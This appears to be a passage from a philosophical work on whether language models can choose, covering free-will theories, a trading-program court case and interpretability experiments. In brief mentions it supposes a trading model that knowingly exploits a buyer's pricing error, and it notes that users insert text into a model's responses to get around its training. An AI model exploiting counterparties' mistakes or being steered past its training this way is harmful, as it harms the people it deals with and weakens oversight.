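2. This agency requires *intrinsic intentionality* and the ability to take an action as one's own.
3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models of the current type have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take an action as their own.
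5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about a dog and means something to her, so its intentionality is intrinsic. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people use it that way. The woman is mistaken if there is no dog, but a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is only faulty.

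Keshet is right that varied answers to the same question are not evidence that a model chooses. The variation comes from a random draw, which adds no more authorship than the shop assistant's coin. But this does not show that models don't choose. Someone who tosses a coin to decide where to have lunch may still be able to choose a career, and a model still computes its scores when the temperature is set to zero and the random draw is removed.

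The argument therefore depends mainly on the fourth premise, and each part of that premise is open to dispute. Keshet supports the claim about meaning with John Searle's argument that handling symbols by rules is not enough for understanding, and with Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols could get a meaning if they are defined only by other symbols. Some models also process images and sound, but Keshet replies that these models often rely on patterns in text instead of what is in the image. That is a fair complaint, but models could come to use images more by degrees, whereas the premise is true only if they lack intrinsic meaning altogether. Keshet also allows that intrinsic meaning may be physical. We then need to know which physical systems have it, and on Dretske's account of learning, some trained systems might.

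The claim that models never take an output as their own is about what happens inside them. Keshet says the computation involves no self-reference, but gives no measurements. A network's general design doesn't show what it has learned to track, and experiments on models' planning and self-monitoring are better evidence.

Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, or produce several answers and keep the most frequent one. Keshet calls all this "statistical selection rather than genuine deliberation". The description fits taking the most frequent answer quite well. But a statistical process can still be deliberation, unless people don't deliberate either, since they accumulate noisy evidence to a threshold, which is statistical too. Turing compared this way of arguing to peeling an onion. We find a mental operation we can explain mechanically, say that it is not the real mind,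 and strip it off to look underneath. If we keep going, we may find nothing inside the last skin. He admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument, and it isn't, but anyone who says "mere statistics" still has to say what else they expected to find.

In an appendix, Keshet answers four objections:

- *We can usefully treat models as having beliefs and desires.* Keshet replies that this helps us predict them but doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to the model.
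- *Mental states are defined by their causal roles, so anything with the right organisation has them* (a view called *functionalism*). Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not give a system meaning or ownership, and that organisation alone is not enough.
- *Free will requires only the right kind of causes, as compatibilists say.* Keshet accepts this but says that statistical correlations control the models, not reasons.
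- *Models produce sophisticated moral arguments.* Keshet replies that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

The reply to functionalism is the weakest. Functionalists already agree that matching outputs is not enough. They care about what happens between input and output, which is how they can deny that Block's table has a mind. The reply to compatibilism assumes that correlations and reasons exclude each other. But a model may have learned from correlations in text to treat a bribe differently from a thank-you card, and then its answers would depend on the same facts that are our reasons for doing so. The promise example is stronger, because a person who noticed the contradiction would feel some pressure to resolve it. But we can also test how a model responds when we show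 it both of its answers.

The argument's conclusion is about responsibility, so even if every premise were true, the argument would not show that models never choose. A two-year-old who wants the red cup and refuses the blue one has chosen, though nobody would ask her to justify it.

### Treating a machine as an agent

The first of those objections comes from Daniel Dennett, whose *The Intentional Stance* (1987) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, assume it will do what it was designed to do, or treat it as having beliefs and desires and ask what it would be rational for it to do. Someone playing against a chess program has to use the third, because tracing the electronics or the code would take far too long. Treating a thermostat as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees also works, but adds nothing to what we already know from its design.

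Dennett held that if we can reliably predict a wide range of something's behaviour by treating it as a believer, then it has beliefs in the only sense that anything does. On this view, there is no intrinsic meaning for Keshet to appeal to, and people's thoughts get their meaning in the same way as a machine's.

Block's table is awkward for Dennett because we could predict its replies by treating it as a sensible adviser. His defenders can point out that the table is too big to exist. Any machine that could fit in the universe would have to produce its replies without storing them all, and its success would be evidence that it does something like thinking. This seems a good reply about real machines, but defenders who give it concede that what happens inside a machine matters, and that successful prediction is only evidence of what happens there.

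Martela's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) applies Dennett's idea to *agents*, which combine a language model with a memory, a planner and some means of acting. Following the philosopher Christian List, Martela says that free will requires intentional agency, genuine alternatives and control over one's actions. For List, an agent has genuine alternatives if more than one action is open to it when we describe it in terms of its goals and beliefs, even if its actions are physically determined. Martela claims only *functional* free will for these agents. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains that this leaves open whether anyone is "truly free" in some deeper sense.

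Martela considers two cases. One is Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft by setting itself tasks, writing code to carry them out and revising the code when it fails. The other is an imaginary military drone called Spitenik. Martela argues that both meet all three conditions. He told The Debrief that we need to assume the latest agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them.

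Martela's conclusion goes further than the evidence. If we know that Voyager is trying to make an iron pickaxe, we can predict that it will look for iron, and adding that it is *free* to do so doesn't improve the prediction. One of the two cases is also fictional, so its control over its actions is stipulated in the story. Martela makes a better case for the more modest claim that Voyager's behaviour depends on its goals and on how its attempts turn out. The chess program's behaviour also depends on both, but the program has only one goal and never sets itself another.

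Other philosophers would not go even that far. Van Lier, for example, would keep the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to", and questions in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* whether language models are agents in that sense. Whether something was up to Voyager is close to our original question, and we can't answer it by showing that a prediction is useful.

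### What a trading program knew

Judges have already had to decide what a program can know. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned thirteen cryptocurrency trades that computers made in April 2017 without human involvement. Quoine, which ran the exchange, had changed some passwords without updating one of its own programs, and this left the exchange short of orders. Its software then registered two customers as unable to cover their loans and automatically bought the currency ether for them at the best price available. That price was about 10 bitcoin per ether, some 250 times the market rate. It came from a program belonging to a trading firm, B2C2, whose programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set it as the fallback for when the program had too few orders to work from. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

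A contract can be void if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until they were over. The trial judge decided in 2019 that the court should look at what the programmer, Boonen, knew when he wrote the program. The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed, and added that anything the programmer or operator learned before the trade also counts. It asked whether Boonen had known that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and had set out to profit from that. He had not, so the contracts stood.

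One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen himself had emailed the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". But Mance did not suggest that the program knew anything either.

The majority relied on B2C2's program being *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. They also said that it could do only what its programmer had written it to do. These are separate properties. A language model at zero temperature gives the same output every time, apart from small hardware variations, yet no programmer decided what that output would be. And if Boonen had added a random number to his price, that would have made the program non-deterministic without giving it any more knowledge. The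 court's reasoning therefore depends on somebody having decided how the program would respond, which is true of written rules and much less true of training.

Some of the reasoning still applies to trained models. The court said that programmers need only foresee the type of mistake, not the particular one, so a firm that had seen its model exploit obvious pricing errors in tests, and kept using it for that reason, could hardly plead ignorance. The case is harder if nobody at the firm knew the model might do this. Suppose that a trading model writes in its working notes, just before it sells, that the buyer's price must be an error. If only the programmers' knowledge counts, the firm did not know of the error, and firms would have a good reason not to read the notes. Counting the notes would mean the firm knew something that no person there did. The trial judge left room for this when he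 excluded from his ruling the case of a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". A court could count the notes without deciding whether the model had chosen to sell.

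## Tests for planning, goals and self-monitoring in language models

A trading model's notes may not describe how it reached its decision, which would matter to a court that relied on them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the calculation inside the network and found that one part estimated the sum at about 92 while another determined that the last digit was 5, which together gave 95. The model had probably learned its explanation from text about the method schools teach, but it had learned a different method for doing the addition.

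To find out whether a model plans, pursues goals or monitors itself, researchers have to change something inside the model or in its situation and see what else changes, because they can't tell just by asking the model.

### Rabbit or habit

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A language model produces one word at a time, so Haiku could have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. To check, the researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate Haiku's workings. This network consists of *features*, many of which become active for a recognisable concept, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

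An active feature might have no effect on what the model writes, so the researchers also altered features inside Haiku. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the middle of the line to lead up to it. They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. A poem about the moon had continued "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "rabbit" inserted, the line became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In the carrot couplet, altering the features changed the ending only when it was done at the line break.

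This is strong evidence that Haiku planned ahead in these cases, but how often it does so is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to report successes. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and describes planning circuits similar to Haiku's.

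The model's writing of the couplet meets some of the requirements for a choice. Two candidate words were present before the model wrote the line, and the one it selected shaped the words leading up to it. The selection probably also depended on the poem's purpose, since a request for a couplet about a nun would presumably have favoured "habit". But the person who wrote the prompt supplied that purpose, and the experiment did not test whether the model had any of its own.

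### Did you mean to say that?

In the Kohnstamm phenomenon, people's arms may seem to float up because the brain has no copy of its own command to check the movement against. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for a comparable check in Claude models. He showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say "bread", it typically said this was an accident.

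The model could have worked this out by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" was an unlikely answer. To test this, Lindsey inserted a pattern of activity representing "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the answer. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned the answer significantly less often. Inserting a pattern for a different word, or inserting the matching pattern after the answer, did not have this effect. The text of the conversation was the same each time, so rereading cannot explain the difference. The model's judgement depended partly on what it had been representing before the word appeared.

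When the model accepted "bread" as its own, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind, much as the manager did for his choice of applicant. It could not detect that Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention to say it. Sally's approval of her implanted values has the same weakness.

In Lindsey's other main test, which was harder, he told models that he might insert a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 reported an insertion and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, none of the publicly released models he tested claimed to notice anything. He counted a success only if the model reported the insertion before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it might have inferred the insertion from its own words. He also asked unrelated questions whose answer was no, to check that the insertions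 did not simply make the model say yes. But when he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining that he might insert a thought, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed.

These results count against Keshet's claim that a model's computation involves no self-reference, but they do not show a general ability to introspect. Lindsey suggests that several narrow mechanisms could explain them, such as one that compares a word with the model's earlier prediction. This check would be useful because users sometimes insert text into a model's responses to get around its training. Self-monitoring is also not enough for choice, since a patient with alien hand syndrome knows that the hand is moving but did not choose to move it.

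### What a model can report

According to *global workspace theory*, most of the brain's work is unconscious, and a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. A person can report this information, keep it in mind and reason with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar division in Claude, mostly in Sonnet 4.5. Using a thousand texts, they measured how small changes in the model's internal activity affect its chance of producing each word, immediately or later. They call the patterns they found this way the *J-space*. About 25 of these patterns are strongly active at a time, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

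In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was active in the J-space just before the answer. When they replaced it with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then divided the model's full representation of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, and the part outside it. Swapping the part inside the J-space brought the new answer into the model's five most likely words on 59% of trials. Swapping the part outside it with equal force did so on only 5%.

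Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some connection with speech was to be expected, because they had identified the J-space by its effects on words. A test with verb tenses avoids this problem better. The model read a story set in the past and either predicted the next word or said when the story took place. Both tasks required the tense, and the model's predictions matched it, but "past" appeared in the J-space only when the model had to name the time. The model can therefore use information automatically without making it reportable. Similarly, Anthropic reports that when the researchers stopped the model from using its J-space, it still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive ...".

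Deliberation needs information that can be used in more than one way, although being able to report something is not the same as choosing. A rat's stored score for a lever affects only how strongly the rat presses it, whereas once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to retrieve France's capital, currency or continent, depending on the task.

Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the patterns corresponding to those principles from the J-space largely undid the improvement. So the reasons a model would state can help produce its behaviour, even though the explanation a model gave for 36 + 59 played no part in its answer.

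The J-space differs from the workspace that the theory describes in the brain. Brain signals loop back repeatedly, whereas Claude shares information in a single pass through the network. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this comes with subjective experience.

### An essay about Putin

Psychologists have often found that people who write an essay against their own opinion move towards the opinion they defended. This shift is usually larger, or only happens, when people think they were free to refuse. One explanation is that people who chose to write the essay have to reconcile it with what they believe, while people who were ordered to write it can attribute it to the order.

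In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on a neutral topic, and then rated Putin on four questions. The researchers told it to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions. In the main study, which had 900 conversations, half the prompts for essays about Putin required the model to argue a particular side. In the other half, the researchers told the model that it could "freely choose" but that they had more use for one side.

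| Essay | Shift in rating when ordered | Shift when "free" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

The shifts are relative to the neutral essay and measured in standard deviations. Offering a choice made them about a third larger in both directions.

Part of the shift could occur because the essay was still in the text the model was continuing, and praise tends to lead to more praise. Lehr and colleagues argue that this would not explain the extra shift after a "free" choice. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, did not account for the extra shift either. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has something that works like a human self, though they leave open how closely its mechanism resembles ours.

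A simpler explanation is that a conversation in which someone freely chooses to praise Putin reads like a conversation with someone who likes him, so a model trained to continue text plausibly would rate him higher. We could test this by showing the conversation to another model and asking what the writer thinks of Putin. If its answers shifted by the same amount, the effect would not depend on having a self. Besides offering a choice, the "free" prompt also explained what the researchers needed, which the other prompt did not.

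GPT-4o is now an old model, and one politician is a narrow basis for conclusions about selfhood. Newer work on "cognitive dissonance" in models does not necessarily test whether a free choice strengthens their opinions. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) instead examines how models respond when someone challenges their statements about 12 health claims, using sources of different authority and evidence of different quality.

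### Eighteen runs without a task

If models have preferences of their own, these might show when nobody gives them a task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a memory and told them, "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each model had three runs of ten rounds and left itself a note at the end of each round.

The runs fell into three patterns. In some, the model set itself a project, such as designing an algorithm based on ant trails. In others, it ran experiments on itself, and in the rest it wrote philosophy about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 produced projects in all three runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy in all three. Grok 4 showed each pattern once. If each run had been equally likely to fall into any of the patterns, a model would have had a one in nine chance of showing the same pattern in all three runs. We would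 then expect fewer than one of the six models to do so, but three did.

The consistency between runs is less impressive because Szeider used temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which left little randomness to make them differ. But low temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Grok varied at 0 while Opus stuck to philosophy at 0.2. The instructions may also have encouraged some of the behaviour by describing the model as an agent for "continuous exploration" that exists in cycles. Szeider thinks the patterns most likely come from the models' training on human text.

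That origin would not by itself stop the preferences from being the models' own, just as a person's upbringing doesn't stop their preferences from being theirs. But the runs don't show whether the models had reasons for what they did. The clerk who returns overpayments is just as consistent, but she also responds when a customer says "keep it". The runs didn't test whether Opus would respond in a similar way, because nobody gave it a reason to do anything other than philosophy.

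In one run that tested self-knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin the next round by messaging the operator. Instead it began by reading its own notes, then explained that this was consistent with its nature. That explanation would have fitted either outcome, so it is little evidence of self-knowledge.

### Baskets and suggestions

A choice should depend more on what the options are worth than on how someone presents them. A *nudge* changes the presentation to make one option more likely to be chosen, without ruling out the others. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested eight models on a game that people had already played. The player chooses a basket of prizes, each worth a known number of points, but must spend points to see how many of each prize a basket contains.

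When the game offered one basket as the default, people ended up with it 88% of the time, compared with 51% for an equivalent basket that wasn't labelled as the default. Three of the models, including GPT-4o, took the default almost every time. This was reasonable, because the default was the basket with the most prizes, and the models earned at least as much as people did.

The models did worse when the game suggested a random basket at the start and revealed its largest number of prizes. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, while the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. The models earned 137 to 159 points a game, and people earned 172. Showing the models examples of how people had played made their behaviour more human in some respects, but they were still sensitive to nudges.

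Cherep and colleagues suspect that training taught the models to please users, so they treated a suggestion as a request. If so, the models may have been responding to a reason, though not one relevant to the game. An assistant that follows every recommendation would still be a poor choice for shopping on someone's behalf. The newest models in the study were o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so we cannot infer from the figures how current models behave. The nudges also affected people, so the difference between people and the models is one of degree, in how much their decisions depend on the options' value.

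### Agent or device?

These experiments test for particular abilities. Some researchers have instead tried to define mathematically what it is to pursue a goal. They start from Dennett's idea of treating something as a believer with desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *AI Wellbeing* that, for Dennett, this must account for the thing's behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does. They give the example of a character in a simulated town, run by a language model, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The character invited all the other residents and asked them what they would like to do there. Without the goal, little would connect these conversations.

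In 2018 Laurent Orseau and two colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that goes directly from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by a goal that its outputs serve. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system is an agent, given its behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) + P(behaviour | device) × P(device)]

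Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner makes ten moves across a room after someone has rearranged the furniture. If it is trying to reach its charger, each of those moves had a probability of 0.9. If it is following a fixed route, each had a probability of 0.5. The ten moves together are therefore 1.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 357, times as likely if it is trying to reach its charger. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now be 99.7% sure that the vacuum cleaner is an agent in this sense. In a full calculation, we would consider many possible goals and devices, and give more weight to the simpler ones.

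This measure can separate a chess program from a thermostat. "It tries to win" is much shorter than a list of the chess program's moves in every position, whereas the thermostat's goal is no shorter than its rule. But because the calculation uses only behaviour, it would, like Dennett's view, count Block's table of stored conversations as an agent.

### Reversing the controls

Zachary Kenton and his colleagues proposed another definition of an agent in 2022, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A person would soon stop switching it on, but a thermostat will keep doing so whenever the room gets cold, making the room colder still. The thermostat is therefore not an agent under this definition.

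Kenton's test resembles the one in which each press of a lever made mice wait longer for a drink. It complements outcome devaluation by changing how the agent can get a result instead of how much the agent wants it. Block's table would fail Kenton's test if we changed the effects of its words in a way that nobody had written into its entries.

Whether a system adapts depends on what we count as the system. If the engineers had known that the heater cooled the room, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its engineers does adapt. Similarly, a trained game-playing program's moves may be fixed, but the training process would have produced different ones in a different game. A language model's connections are also fixed after training, but it can adapt within a conversation. If we tell it that the button marked "delete" now saves a file, it may start using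 that button to save.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel and his colleagues argue that whether anything is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary, what we count as its actions, which goals we consider and what sort of change we expect it to adapt to. On their account, any measurement of agency depends on these decisions.

An answer can still be wrong. A passenger's speed also depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but we can get either measurement wrong. If we want to know whether a *model* chose something, we should hold its developers' decisions fixed and ask what the model would do, because otherwise we may credit it with the developers' ability to adapt. It is less obvious whether to include the model's memory and tools, since the character who planned the party needed a record of whom it had met.

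### Imitating a chooser

A language model's statements about its choices are weak evidence that it makes any. It has learned from an enormous amount of writing by and about people who choose, so it might be following something like a script, as an actor does when his character turns down a job every night, whatever the salary. GPT-4o's continued support for a "free" essay and Opus's philosophy are also weak evidence, because human writing contains many people who stand by their decisions and machines that wonder what they are.

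The experiments that altered the models internally are better evidence. Lindsey and colleagues inserted "rabbit" into the model's internal state at the line break without changing the prompt, so the prompt could not have caused the change in what the model wrote. This shows that the model plans towards a word, but a good imitator might plan too.

To distinguish choosing from following a script, we should look at situations the script is unlikely to cover. Suppose we invent two buttons that each produce a different kind of token, and tell a model what each token is worth. After it has practised, we mention in passing that one kind is now worthless. We also swap the buttons and put the label "recommended" on the wrong one. To do well, the model has to combine facts it learned separately and ignore the label. We then alter the model's internal representation of what a token is worth, without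 changing the text. If its selection changes accordingly, that representation was guiding the selection.

A model that passed all these tests could still have learned to do so by imitating people. That would not matter much, because the model would still be selecting between alternatives based on their results, just as someone who imitates chess players well enough to beat new opponents is playing chess. But we would not yet know whether it wanted the tokens or was only carrying out our request, because we had told it what they were worth.

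We could look for wants that nobody assigned to a model by testing what it will give up to satisfy them. For example, we could offer Opus points for doing a dull task instead of philosophy, without telling it which to prefer. If it switched for a single point, its consistency in Szeider's three runs was probably just what it does when nothing else is on offer. If it switched only for many points, however we worded the offer, we would have some reason to say that it prefers philosophy.

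## The case for a difference in kind, and the case for no difference

Many philosophers think that the ability to choose, unlike the strength of a preference, does not come in degrees. They have looked for something that choosers have and everything else lacks, and have proposed reason, self-consciousness and the power to do otherwise.

### Descartes's two tests

Descartes, in *Discourse on the method* (1637), described two tests for telling a person from a machine built to look like one. The first is conversation. He thought a machine might ask what we want if touched in one place and cry out in pain if touched in another, but it could not arrange its words to suit whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can.

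The second test is action. Descartes argued that a machine might do many things better than any of us but would fail at others, which would show that it did not act from knowledge. He called reason a "universal instrument" that works in every situation, whereas a machine's parts need a special arrangement for each action. He thought it practically impossible for one machine to contain enough arrangements to cope with everything in life.

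The language models of 2026 pass the first test as Descartes stated it, since they give relevant replies on almost any subject. He would not have counted a parrot's words as speech, because they do not show that the parrot thinks what it says. Keshet makes a similar complaint about models. But Descartes's evidence was that a parrot, unlike a language model, doesn't vary its words to fit the conversation.

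It is less clear whether machines have passed the second test. Deep Blue fitted Descartes's description, because it played superb chess and could do nothing else. A current language model can discuss chess, write a program and plan a holiday. But most models control no body, and they do some tasks much worse than others. Human abilities are also uneven, and a chess grandmaster may be bad at soothing a baby. Descartes did not say how uneven a performer can be and still have reason.

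His explanation of why machines must fail has held up worst. He assumed that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each occasion, like Block's table of stored conversations, which would be too large to fit in the universe. A trained network uses the same set of numbers for every sentence, including sentences nobody has written before.

A follower of Descartes can reply that Descartes offered the tests as ways to detect machines, and that a machine that passes them need not have a soul. That is fair, but it leaves the follower with no observable sign of the soul. The philosopher Helen Steward points out in *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, that few Western philosophers now believe in an immaterial soul anyway.

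### Taking a desire as a reason

Immanuel Kant located the difference in how a desire leads to action. He thought that inclinations determine what animals do but only influence what people do. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he claimed that an inclination can move a free agent only if she has taken it up into her *maxim*, the principle on which she acts. Suppose an official wants the money in an envelope on her desk. On Kant's view, she takes it only if she treats wanting it as a good enough reason, on some principle such as "I'll take what I need when nobody will find out".

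The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard bases a modern version of the case for a difference in kind on self-consciousness. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that a person can notice a desire, step back from it and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. Once the person has asked, the desire alone can't settle the question. In her view, an animal doesn't ask this because it attends to what it wants, such as food, and not to its own wanting.

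People rarely ask themselves this question, and a practised driver doesn't ask it before she brakes. Kantians usually answer that adopting a reason need not be a separate event. The driver has adopted one if she can say why she braked and would have acted differently had she thought the reason was bad. But this does not cover the people in Oh and Collins's maze, who pressed an old key they no longer had any reason to press and corrected themselves a moment later. Either a habit moved them without their adopting it, or the first key press was not their action at all. The second option is hard to believe, because it puts a habit that people built and can retrain in the same class as a startle.

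Matthew Boyle, another American philosopher, thinks the problem starts with picturing reason as a supervisor. He calls a theory *additive* if it first explains perceiving and desiring without mentioning reflection, then adds a separate capacity to monitor and regulate them (Boyle 2016, *Additive Theories of Rationality*). He prefers the *transformative* view, on which reason changes perception and desire themselves. A hungry woman who smells bread may want to buy it, save half for her son or keep to her fast. On this view, her hunger is from the start something she can act on for a reason.

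According to *The Intellectual Animal* (2019), Boyle modelled his case against additive theories on the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas's objections to the idea that a person has one soul for sensing and another for reasoning. If the woman's hunger were exactly like a dog's, her reason could only control it from outside, as an owner controls a dog, and it would be unclear why the hunger was *hers*. Boyle counts Descartes among the additive theorists, though *Human Rationality* (2021) questions whether he was one.

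The summary of a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, states the awkward consequence that if other animals do not perceive in precisely the sense in which we do, they do not perceive at all. Boyle can reply that human and animal perception are different species of the same genus, so both are perception. This answers the objection, but Boyle must then grant that the two have something in common. Researchers rely on that common part when they study habits in mice to learn about people.

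The transformative view has a more serious limitation, because it distinguishes kinds of *creature*. The driver is a rational animal both when she startles and when she swerves, so that fact can't explain why only the swerve was a choice. Boyle could say that reasons can influence the swerve and not the startle, but that is a claim about particular responses, and we would have to check whether reasons can influence each one.

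### Settling what was open

Steward draws her line much lower. She takes a distinction between one-way and two-way powers from the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus. Copper sulphate has only a *one-way power* to dissolve, because it can't do anything else in water under the right conditions. A woman who can raise her arm has a *two-way power*, because she can also refrain, even if every earlier circumstance is the same. When she uses this power, she *settles* whether her arm goes up, which was an open question until then.

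Steward thinks many animals have such powers. Instinct gives a cow the aim of grazing but does not fix each step she takes across the field. A dog can urinate now or chase the stick someone has just thrown. Steward's most striking example is *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders. After failing to lure one out of the middle of its web, a *Portia* disappeared for about an hour, came out on a rock high above, lowered itself on a thread and swung in to eat its prey.

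Antony Eagle's *AJP Book Note*, a review of Steward's book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), sets out her main argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. A deterministic world has only one possible future.
2. An animal can move itself only in a world with more than one possible future.
3. Some animals do move themselves.
4. So our world is not deterministic.

Steward's argument draws a conclusion about physics from the way animals behave. It depends mostly on the second premise, which Steward defends by saying that to act is to settle something, and that nobody can settle what was already settled. Eagle says his own idea of acting does not commit him to this. People once thought that a well-adapted animal must have had a designer, he says, but they still called animals well adapted after they stopped believing in the designer. In the same way, if physicists found that deterministic laws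 govern every particle of a cow, we would still say that she walks across the field.

Steward appeals to developmental psychology for evidence that everyone shares her concept. *Animal Agency* (Steward 2009) describes an experiment in which twelve-month-old babies watched an animation of a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large circle. When the experimenters removed the obstacle, the babies looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across, which suggests that the pointless jump surprised them. So they seem to have understood the circle as having a goal well before children can usually think about other people's beliefs. But they expected it to take the most efficient route. They predicted its movement from its goal, as the sister predicted what the woman with the job offer would do, and nothing in the result suggests that they thought its path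 was open.

In a 2023 interview with the philosopher Stephen Law, Steward also denied that science supports determinism. Physical laws limit what she can do, she said, but nobody has shown that they dictate it. Law suggested generalising from cases like the planets, which turn out to follow physical laws whenever astronomers look closely. She answered that planets are unusually orderly, and that nobody can predict where a banknote dropped in a windy square will land. Her argument is a good reason not to assume determinism, but it does not answer Eagle, who asks what we would say if determinism turned out to be true.

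Steward also has to explain how an animal can settle something that is neither determined nor a matter of luck, and she admits in a later paper, also called *Animal Agency* (Steward, 2022), that this needs much more work. Her notion of action is so broad that it includes absent-mindedly scratching an itch or fiddling with a necklace, even if the person did not intend it. Her two-way power therefore separates agents from mechanisms, but much of what agents do falls short of choosing.

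### Torn between two efforts

The American philosopher Robert Kane holds that free will requires indeterminism only at certain moments in a life. *Libertarianism* (Kane 2009) defines free will as the power to be the ultimate originator of at least some of one's own purposes. Kane can accept that Luther's character left him no alternative when he refused to recant, as long as Luther was responsible for that character. Luther would have been responsible for it if some of the earlier choices that formed it were undetermined. Kane calls these undetermined choices *self-forming actions*.

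In Kane's best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. Kane suggests that this conflict creates noise in her brain, which leaves the outcome undetermined, and that she is trying to do both. Whichever effort succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do, for reasons she had. This is Kane's answer to the luck objection.

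The philosopher Leigh Vicens criticises this account because it seems irrational to try to do two things that exclude each other, and because it is unclear what it means to make an effort to form a particular intention. *Kane is Not Able* endorses both criticisms. Kane replies that the woman is torn because she has strong reasons on both sides, so it makes sense for her to try for both until one prevails. People do struggle to bring themselves to turn back, but usually someone in that struggle already thinks she ought to turn back and is fighting the temptation to walk on, not making an equal effort to give in to it.

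Another objection is to Kane's view that a settled character determines many choices. *Self-Forming Actions, Non-Self-Forming Actions, and Indeterminism* argues that, given his own naturalistic assumptions, all choices are undetermined, and that this threatens his idea of self-formation. The models of choice discussed earlier also support the first claim. Maoz and colleagues' model included noise even when people clearly preferred one charity, though less of it. If such noise is what leaves a choice undetermined, self-forming actions are just the choices that it affects most.

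### The first choice

If choosing requires a power that a creature either has or lacks, there should have been a first animal that had it, and every child who has it should have acquired it at some moment.

Steward thinks agency evolved as animals came to have several competing goals and had to solve problems with no single best solution. She leaves out the paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating tiny hairs. If the temperature and acidity of the water turn out to fix its movements, it has nothing left to settle. She recognises that the same reasoning might later exclude worms, then cows, then humans, but thinks mechanical explanations become less adequate as animals become more complex. She adds that the boundary need not be sharp, since red differs from pink even if some shades are not clearly either.

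By the definition in the first section, a difference with such intermediate cases is not a difference in kind. Steward could answer that only the boundary between species is blurred, and that any particular movement either was settled in advance or wasn't. That would restore a sharp distinction, but nobody can tell which side of it a given movement falls on. For example, Maye and colleagues' flies turned unpredictably in a blank drum, and the process behind the turns may have been either deterministic or open.

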